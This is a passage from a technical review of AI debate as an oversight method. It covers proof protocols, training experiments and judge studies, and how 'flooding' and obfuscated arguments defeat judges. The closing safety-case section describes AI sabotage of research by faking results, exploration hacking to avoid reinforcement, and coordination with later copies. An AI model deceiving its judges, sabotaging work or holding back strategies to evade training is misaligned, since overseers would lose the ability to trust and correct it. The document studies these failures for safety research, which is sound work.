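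Small errors in such figures could add up over a long task, so this version needs the result to be robust. If no figure is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most Kδ, for some modest number K. The average of a thousand people's answers meets this condition easily, but whether an odd or even number of them said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgments grows with K². The proof shows only that this number doesn't depend on T, and its constants are enormous. Even with K equal to 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million judgments for one disputed step.

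The more serious limitation is that somebody has to write out the complete argument, and Bob has to be able to check all of it.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) found that the judge needs to read very few bits of a debate to reach the right verdict.

Their method applies the same idea to the judge's own work. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in the computation that the judge would otherwise have to perform. Bob names one operation. The judge checks that operation by reading its name, its two inputs and Alice's result. Naming one of m operations takes log₂ m bits, and the inputs and result take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

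If Alice writes twice as much, the judge therefore has to read one more bit. The same method works for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, and the number of bits the judge reads is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't read far fewer bits than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20 bits, and reading at random would save at most three.

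This would be a complete defence against flooding if Bob could always find the false operation. The proof, like the one from 2018, assumes that he can. It also assumes that a bit means the same thing wherever it appears, but a sentence from a real argument may make no sense without the page before it. The researchers leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge is a language model whose workings they cannot inspect.

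### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments, changes which debater has to locate a mistake. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into sub-claims. The estimator never has to choose a sub-claim to attack, and only says how likely each one is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

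1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. It can also say how they are connected, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply about the original claim. If they differ from the estimator's first figure in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If they differ in the other direction, the estimator gains.
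5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of the new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims that must all be true, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover must then pick one and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If it says too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover fails to profit because it can't find the error, just as the honest critic in OpenAI's recursive debates lost because she couldn't find it.

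An honest prover needs protection from a dishonest estimator. Suppose a claim is true but the estimator gives it only a 20% chance. Once the prover has split the claim, the estimator can give accurate probabilities for the sub-claims, but it would then contradict its first estimate and be penalized for an error of 80 percentage points. Or it can stay consistent by giving false probabilities for the sub-claims. This second option is dangerous because the estimator could spread the error across many sub-claims, so that each probability is only slightly wrong.

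The protocol prevents this by requiring stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors fall in the worst possible pattern. If ρ is 4, an error of 80 points in the conclusion requires an error of at least 20 points in some sub-claim. The honest prover picks that sub-claim. The error shrinks to a quarter of its size, but each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, so the estimator gains nothing by delaying.

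If a conclusion depends on all ten sub-claims, ρ is 10, because a 5% chance of error in each can add up to a 50% chance of error in the conclusion. An honest prover with only this kind of argument may lose, so the protocol rejects some true answers. It does not reward false ones, because the soundness proof doesn't depend on stability.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The first preprint of the proof defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors.

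Even the corrected theorem does not yet give a practical training method. It holds on average over many questions, so the estimator may still fail on a particular one. The proof's bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, which rules out splitting a claim into dozens of parts. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, and it constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate.

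The reward for honesty is also very small. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average of 1/256 of a point per debate. A prover that answers correctly 80% of the time can earn up to about 80% of that, so the incentive to fix the remaining errors is less than a thousandth of a point.

### Testing how fragile an argument is

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of arguments without using the estimated probabilities. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. The designer sets ρ, a limit on how sensitive an argument may be, and d, the number of levels.

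1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into q sub-claims and says whether each one is true. If the agreed rule, applied to these answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses at once.
3. Bob calculates how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn her conclusion. If the result is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice has to defend what she said about it, and they return to step 2.
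5. After d splits, a human judges the one claim that remains. Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone accepts that it is if most of the 99 papers on the subject are sound and support it. She says that 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing or even suspecting which papers are bad, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false sub-claim.

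If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would have only a 2% chance of finding it.

| Papers that Alice says support her | Fewest she must be wrong about if her claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
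| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is one divided by the chance of finding an error. If the limit is 4, Alice must claim at least 66 papers to avoid losing immediately.

### Fractional block sensitivity

A majority vote treats all papers alike, but other arguments have sub-claims that matter more than the rest. The measure that covers every case is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of sub-claims critical if being wrong about all of them would overturn the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

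ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about form a critical set. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

For example, suppose a bridge is safe if the design calculations are right and at least one of two inspections was sound. Alice says that all three are in order. The calculations are a critical set by themselves, and the two inspections together are another. Bob gives the calculations a weight of 1 and each inspection a weight of ½, so ρ is 2. He checks the calculations half the time and each inspection a quarter of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least an even chance of checking a claim that is wrong. If he had chosen each of the three equally often, he would have found an error in the calculations only a third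 of the time.

When a conclusion needs all q of its sub-claims, each one is a critical set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity ρ equals q. A five-step proof therefore has a sensitivity of 5 and would fail a limit of 4, while the survey of 99 papers passes with 3.9. The rule penalises fragile arguments, whether they are long or short. Adding independent evidence lowers an argument's sensitivity even though it makes the argument longer, but adding another necessary step raises it.

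This is a much better target than length for a rule against flooding. In the survey, extra papers can make a false conclusion easier to expose, because Alice has to be wrong about more of those papers.

### The cost of a deep argument

Each sub-claim may need its own argument. If Bob picks a false sub-claim, Alice has to defend it with another split, and he again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. After d levels, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Checking everything would mean looking at qᵈ claims.

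| How each claim splits | q | Sensitivity | Levels | Claims at the bottom | Guaranteed chance of exposing a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 99 | about 4 | 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 99 | 50 | 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Two steps, both necessary | 2 | 2 | 6 | 64 | 1 in 64 |

In the first row, about 190 debates are enough to expose a false answer 95% of the time. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so 190 judgments replace nearly a million. The last row is the obfuscated argument with 64 leaves from the previous section. It stays within a limit of 2 on ρ at every split, yet the protocol does no better than checking a leaf at random. The designer therefore has to limit the depth as well as ρ.

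The theory leaves out judges' errors, which matter more as the number of debates grows. Li and colleagues define the right answer as whatever the human judge would say, so an honest Alice never loses and one loss proves that she was wrong. But if real judges wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates 85% of the time. The judge's error rate has to be well below 1/ρᵈ for a single loss to be good evidence that she was wrong. Asking several people each question and taking a majority vote would reduce accidental errors, but not mistakes that most people share.

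### Advantages and gaps

The new protocol gives a guarantee for each question, rather than on average as in prover-estimator debate. It should also be easier to train. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on how the prover plays, so the estimator has to adapt whenever the prover changes. In the new protocol, Bob does the same calculation whatever Alice does. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither needs to predict the other.

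But the guarantee for Alice applies only if she has an argument below the limit. Suppose her claim is true and 55 of the 99 papers support it. With a limit of 4, she loses if she reports the true number. If she falsely adds 11 papers to reach 66, Bob has only a one in six chance of picking a false one. The rule can therefore reward a debater for exaggerating the evidence for a true claim, at least if the debate is run only a few times. Over ten debates, she would have only a 16% chance of never being caught.

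The protocol also relies on the judge to reject a bad split. Suppose only 40 of the 99 papers support Alice. She leaves out 45 of the other 59, so 40 of the 54 papers on her list support her. Everything she says about those 54 papers is true, and the list's sensitivity is only about 3. Bob can't find a false sub-claim, because the fault lies in her choice of papers. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a split is valid, and allow the agreed rule to exclude any split that is hard to verify. This may be reasonable for a list of papers, but for a physics problem that a dishonest debater has framed wrongly, it assumes away much of what made OpenAI's debates difficult.

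### Why no cleverer rule will help

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can handle fragile arguments efficiently as long as human judgment remains a black box.

The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims, can talk to Alice without limit, and may ask m questions about what a human would say. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always another possible set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ. With few questions, the checker must leave some critical set of bottom-level claims almost unexamined, so it could miss an error there.

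To be right at least 90% of the time in both situations, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. For the three-level survey, treating ρ as exactly 4, that is 52 questions. The new protocol needs a few times as many, so it is close to the best possible.

The bound counts Bob's own predictions of human answers as questions, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it. In that protocol, the human may answer only one question, but the debaters have to work through all qᵈ claims to know which one to ask.

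The result also requires every claim at the bottom of the tree to involve a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. The bound applies only to a particular tree, so Alice may escape it by finding a less sensitive argument for the same answer. If no such argument exists, the only way to escape it is to drop the black-box assumption. An expert who understands why people judge as they do might know where to look for an error, and the bound does not apply to such an expert. The researchers think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but hope that some weaker assumption will be enough.

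The same limit appears when there is only one AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable debaters, one of them truthful. They replace it with an interactive proof, in which a single system answers a series of questions that would probably expose a false result. Because human judgment is a black box, their method needs an extra condition. One such condition is that the result would survive errors in a small share ε of the human answers. The judge then needs only a number of spot checks proportional to 1/ε.

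If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people. That helps with unreliable answers, but it can't make a proof correct when one of its steps is false.

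### Training models on prover-estimator debate

None of these proofs involves a trained model. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they call the first full attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate, and the models learned almost nothing.

The debates used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge. After every round of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. They trained the prover only every fifth round to give the estimator time to adapt, as the theory recommends. Training lasted up to 100 rounds.

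The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Training hardly changed the prover, since a measure of how far it had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows part of the problem. The first sub-claim did not represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, even though its input included the passage. In a debate like this, a judge's ruling on the final sub-claim provides very little information about the original answer, so neither model gets useful feedback.

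Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. Honest play may be the best strategy in the finished game, but that doesn't mean small adjustments to a model will lead it to that strategy. They say the result does not refute the theory. They also say the failures are structural and not merely a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. All three models were small, the debates were shallow, and nothing in the training rewarded the prover for producing coherent sub-claims. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it.

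They write in their abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The second description fits the results better, because the prover barely changed and so cannot have learned much exploitation. By contrast, the critic trained by Wells and colleagues learned a bad strategy very well.

The tiny reward for honesty could produce the same failure even with better models. Suppose the estimator always outputs 50% and the prover can only guess. Under the original scoring, the prover randomly gains or loses half a point in the last round. It would take about 16,000 debates to average this noise down to 1/256 of a point, the size of the honest prover's guaranteed reward in the earlier example. Guan and Hou adapted the scoring, so this calculation doesn't describe their runs, but it shows how a correct incentive can be too weak to learn from.

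They propose building up to the full game in stages. Researchers would first check that the judge's answers are consistent, then train the estimator alone on a set of clean sub-claims, then train both models together, and finally run tests with deliberately hidden flaws.

### Learning who the judge is

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why a sound protocol may fail in training. Earlier proofs mostly analyse debaters who already know how the judge will respond to any argument. In this paper's model, the debaters know only a range of possible judges and must work out which one they face from its verdicts. Each verdict is on a new question, and the debaters never see the correct answers.

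In some of these problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn to after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater who only wants to win the current argument has no reason to try the arguments that would reveal most about the judge.

A few bad verdicts can also do a lot of damage in this model. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which a learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right (here d is not the depth of a debate), but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. With d equal to 20, ten bad verdicts could lead to something like 200 wrong answers instead of about ten. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that language models behave this way. If they do, a judging rule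 that lets only an occasional flood succeed could still spoil the training.

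## Which known failures of AI debate come from flooding?

Guan and Hou's debates failed without any flooding, and so have many others. Asking whether the judge would have reached a different verdict if the debaters had made fewer or shorter arguments helps to sort the failures of AI debate by cause. If so, a limit on volume may help, but otherwise a tighter limit will restrict honest debaters without fixing the failure.

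### Short debates that did not help readers

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate with people, using questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Guan and Hou later used. Fourteen freelance writers argued for a right or a wrong answer about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters, plus one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could look through the story during that time. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

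Those debaters never replied to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written counter-arguments, chose better judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when judges also saw arguments, and 72.2% when they saw both arguments and counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be chance.

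In the first experiment, judges chose an answer 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more often for every extra quotation. But arguments for wrong answers were about as long as arguments for right ones, so the preference for length favored the right answer about as often as the wrong one. Shorter arguments would hardly have changed overall accuracy, although a debater trained on these verdicts would still have had a reason to write more. Lack of time doesn't explain the result either, since time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in earlier trials.

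### What changed in 2023

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, used questions from the same dataset but hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, most of them from the university's debate team, served as debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, each with up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop, but lost a small number of points for each extra round. For comparison, the study also ran "consultancies", in which the judge heard from a single expert who defended a wrong answer half the time.

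Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

They suggest three reasons why debate helped here and not in 2022. Debaters always had to expect another reply, judges could ask questions, and judges depended on the debaters for all their evidence. The last reason is probably the most important. A judge who can search the story has another way to find the answer, but a judge who cannot see the story learns a lot from two opponents who each quote the passages that suit them. The number of rounds seems to matter less. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models.

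The consultancies also show that a judge can read more and still miss key evidence. They averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 2.7 rounds and 3.5% for debates. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. Shortening the consultancy would have left that evidence hidden, but an opponent could have quoted it.

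The researchers also recorded why judges got some debates wrong. An error could have several causes, and these are the ones that bear most on flooding:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debates | Would less text have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | No |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | Possibly |
| The dishonest debater played to a false intuition | 29% | Probably not |
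| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | No, more might have |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | No |
| The debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | Probably |

If shorter debates had prevented every error in the second and last rows, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 91%. The gain would probably have been smaller, because some of those errors also had other causes, and honest debaters, who were already leaving out evidence, would have had even less room for it. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates, perhaps because debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story.

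### A critic no better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence. Judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. A critic first chose whether to agree with the proposer, and the two then exchanged speeches. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last column compares debate with a consultancy in which only the proposer spoke.

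| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

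With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points even though it could solve very few of the puzzles, so the judge's own ability to solve the problems does not explain the pattern. In both failed pairings, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones. The small Qwen judge's critic had an advantage of 0.7 points, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge. This may have caused the failures, but there were only five pairings, and the successful ones also used the most capable models.

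The failed judges also stopped checking solutions for themselves. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked anything out on its own:

| What the judge read | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 67% | 61% |
| Solution and the proposer's speeches | 82% | 67% |
| Solution and the critic's opening | 16% | 25% |
| Full debate | 31% | 53% |

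These judges checked least when they read only the solution and the critic's opening, and about twice as often when they read the rebuttals too. If the amount of text had overwhelmed them, they should have checked least in the full debates. A second opinion seems to have stopped them from checking, whatever its length. Cutting the debate short would not have fixed this, and it made no measurable difference to the scores of the successful judges.

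Even the successful judges may have been copying the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 88% when the critic was right but 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But a judge that copies its critic will repeat the critic's mistakes even when the critic's arguments are short.

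A commenter on that post objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent. A critic that may agree with a correct solution has little reason to flood the judge with objections, so the study's finding that rebuttals made no difference may not hold for critics rewarded for every rejection.

### Speeches that made judges worse

The same post added about 740 mathematics problems, and those results give the clearest sign in the team's work that extra text did harm. With no critic, the judges' scores were lower when the proposer also defended its solution than when the judges saw the solution alone.

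| Judge, on mathematics | Solution only | With the proposer's speeches | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The team read the transcripts and found that the speeches had led judges to agree with wrong solutions. Fewer arguments would have changed verdicts here. The table also shows that debate's apparent benefit depends on the comparison. For gpt-oss-20B, debate seems to help when compared with the proposer's speeches alone, but the judge did just as well with no speeches, so the critic only undid the harm the proposer's speeches had caused.

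It is less clear that length caused the harm, because the speeches added persuasive content as well as words. They also made little difference or helped on the programming problems and puzzles, where Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 71.9 to 76.6.

### Judges held by a prior belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues examined judges who begin with a mistaken view. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each debater had three turns and was told to keep each one within 100 words, so a whole debate took about 600 words.

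The study involved 507 people in several set-ups. Among those who judged a debate alone, 41.3% chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% after it. People who heard from a single advocate did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The AI judges already knew many of the facts, so the researchers instructed them to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each topic. These are the results for three judges told to hold a mistaken one:

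| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

All three judges read the same debates, so length alone can't explain why one moved towards the truth and the other two moved away. Shorter debates would probably have left Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 close to their low starting points. But an assigned belief is a poor substitute for a real one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that the prompt instructed judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons. A judge that kept its assigned view may simply have given more weight to the first instruction.

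Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, failed in a different way. With no assigned belief, it chose the true statement 72.3% of the time before the debate and 47.5% afterwards. The researchers presented each debate in both orders, so a judge that always picked the same position would score exactly 50%. Gemma may have stopped using the content of the arguments altogether. People improved after debates of the same length, which suggests that the judge was too weak, but 600 words may also be enough to flood a model this small. The study did not try shorter debates, so we can't tell from its data which explanation is right.

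Another failure occurred after the debates ended, when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and had to agree on a verdict. The discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. The judges seem to have been swayed by the number of votes, much as inattentive readers are swayed by the number of arguments, but no limit on the debaters' speeches would have prevented this.

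### An effect of speaking order?

In the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used, readers identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is twice the estimated effect of their verbosity strategy. If speaking order caused it, debate has a serious weakness that equal word limits would not fix.

However, the experiment used only four stories, and the researchers kept the same speaking order in every version of a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so any difference between the orders may have arisen because one pair of stories was easier to solve. Running each story in both orders would show whether speaking order made the difference.

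### Sorting the failures

The table puts these results beside the main failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | Likely cause | Would fewer or shorter arguments have changed the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques that grew until they almost always won (Kenton and colleagues) | Flooding | Yes |
| Proposers' speeches that lowered scores in mathematics (Elasky and colleagues) | Flooding or persuasive content | Yes, if the speeches were left out |
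| Verdicts swayed by a second reason that the opponent did not answer (Liu and colleagues) | Length, evidence or the missing reply | Cannot tell |
| A very small judge close to chance | Judge too weak to follow the debate | Cannot tell |
| Two AI judges that moved further from the truth | Assigned belief | Probably not |
| No gain for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B in programming (Elasky and colleagues) | Critic no better than the judge, and a judge that stopped checking | No |
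| Experts who concealed the key passage (Michael and colleagues) | Evidence hidden from the judge | No |
| Harsh, unfounded critiques of correct solutions | No penalty for a false objection | No |
| Obfuscated arguments | An error that neither side can locate | No |

Only the first row is a clear case of flooding, and it comes from preliminary runs. This does not mean that flooding is rare, because most of these experiments could reveal weak judges and missing evidence but gave flooding little chance to appear. Most of the researchers limited the debaters' text in advance, to 500 characters in the first 2022 experiment, 750 characters per turn in 2023 and 100 words per turn in October 2026. Most also used debaters that had not been trained to win under the rules being tested. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with no length limit, flooding appeared quickly.

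The table is more useful as evidence that length limits would not prevent every failure. Kenton and colleagues needed a limit to keep training stable, but the same limit would not stop a judge from copying its critic or an expert from leaving out the decisive passage. Some failures also have more than one cause. For example, the unfounded critiques came from an experiment in which, as Kenton and colleagues point out, the starting model had already largely mastered the problems. Its critic therefore had few real errors to find.

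### What a safety case would need

These causes matter most to someone who wants to rely on debate to keep an AI system safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what that would require. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre and sends back papers. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The argument rests on four claims:

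1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Flooding would break the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, but they need a limit on systematic mistakes, and favouring the longer case is a systematic mistake. Their plan also uses a model that imitates human judges, because people could not judge enough debates. If the model favoured longer arguments and people did not, the claim would fail even with excellent human judges.

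The first and third claims could still be true, but they would no longer be reassuring, because an agent that had mastered the game would be very good at flooding, and continued training would keep rewarding it for that.

The fourth claim would also be weaker. As an extra check, the company would use a paper only if it survived several separate debates. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of false papers. If those mistakes were independent, only one false paper in 100,000 would survive five debates. But if the judge accepts the same 10% every time, because those papers contain more than it can check, one false paper in ten would survive all five.

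Even perfect judging rules would leave much of the argument unproved. The most important gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use the counter-argument that would expose a particular kind of sabotage, so the judge would never have the chance to reward it. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for this by keeping the proposer fixed and training the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the proposer had not been holding back. They have several ideas of this kind but no reliable method.

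Good judging rules also wouldn't show that ordinary training finds the best way to play. Buhl and colleagues point to proofs that good strategies exist and that a simplified kind of game is easy to solve, but neither result covers the training of a large model. Their plan also relies on prover-estimator debate, which depends on the agent having stable arguments.

The evidence for the second claim is also much weaker than a safety case requires. In the 2023 debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues note that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have defeated the honest side. Average accuracy in debates like these cannot show how often a system would be wrong if it had been trained in a way that searched for such strategies.

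The fourth claim depends more on the data centre than on the debate. Buhl and colleagues assume that effective sabotage would take many bad actions, and that wiping the data centre after each run would stop the agent from spreading them over several runs. They note that an agent might still coordinate with later copies of itself, or mislead researchers through papers without false statements. If a single wrong action could cause a disaster, the third and fourth claims would both fail, because retraining would come too late. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.
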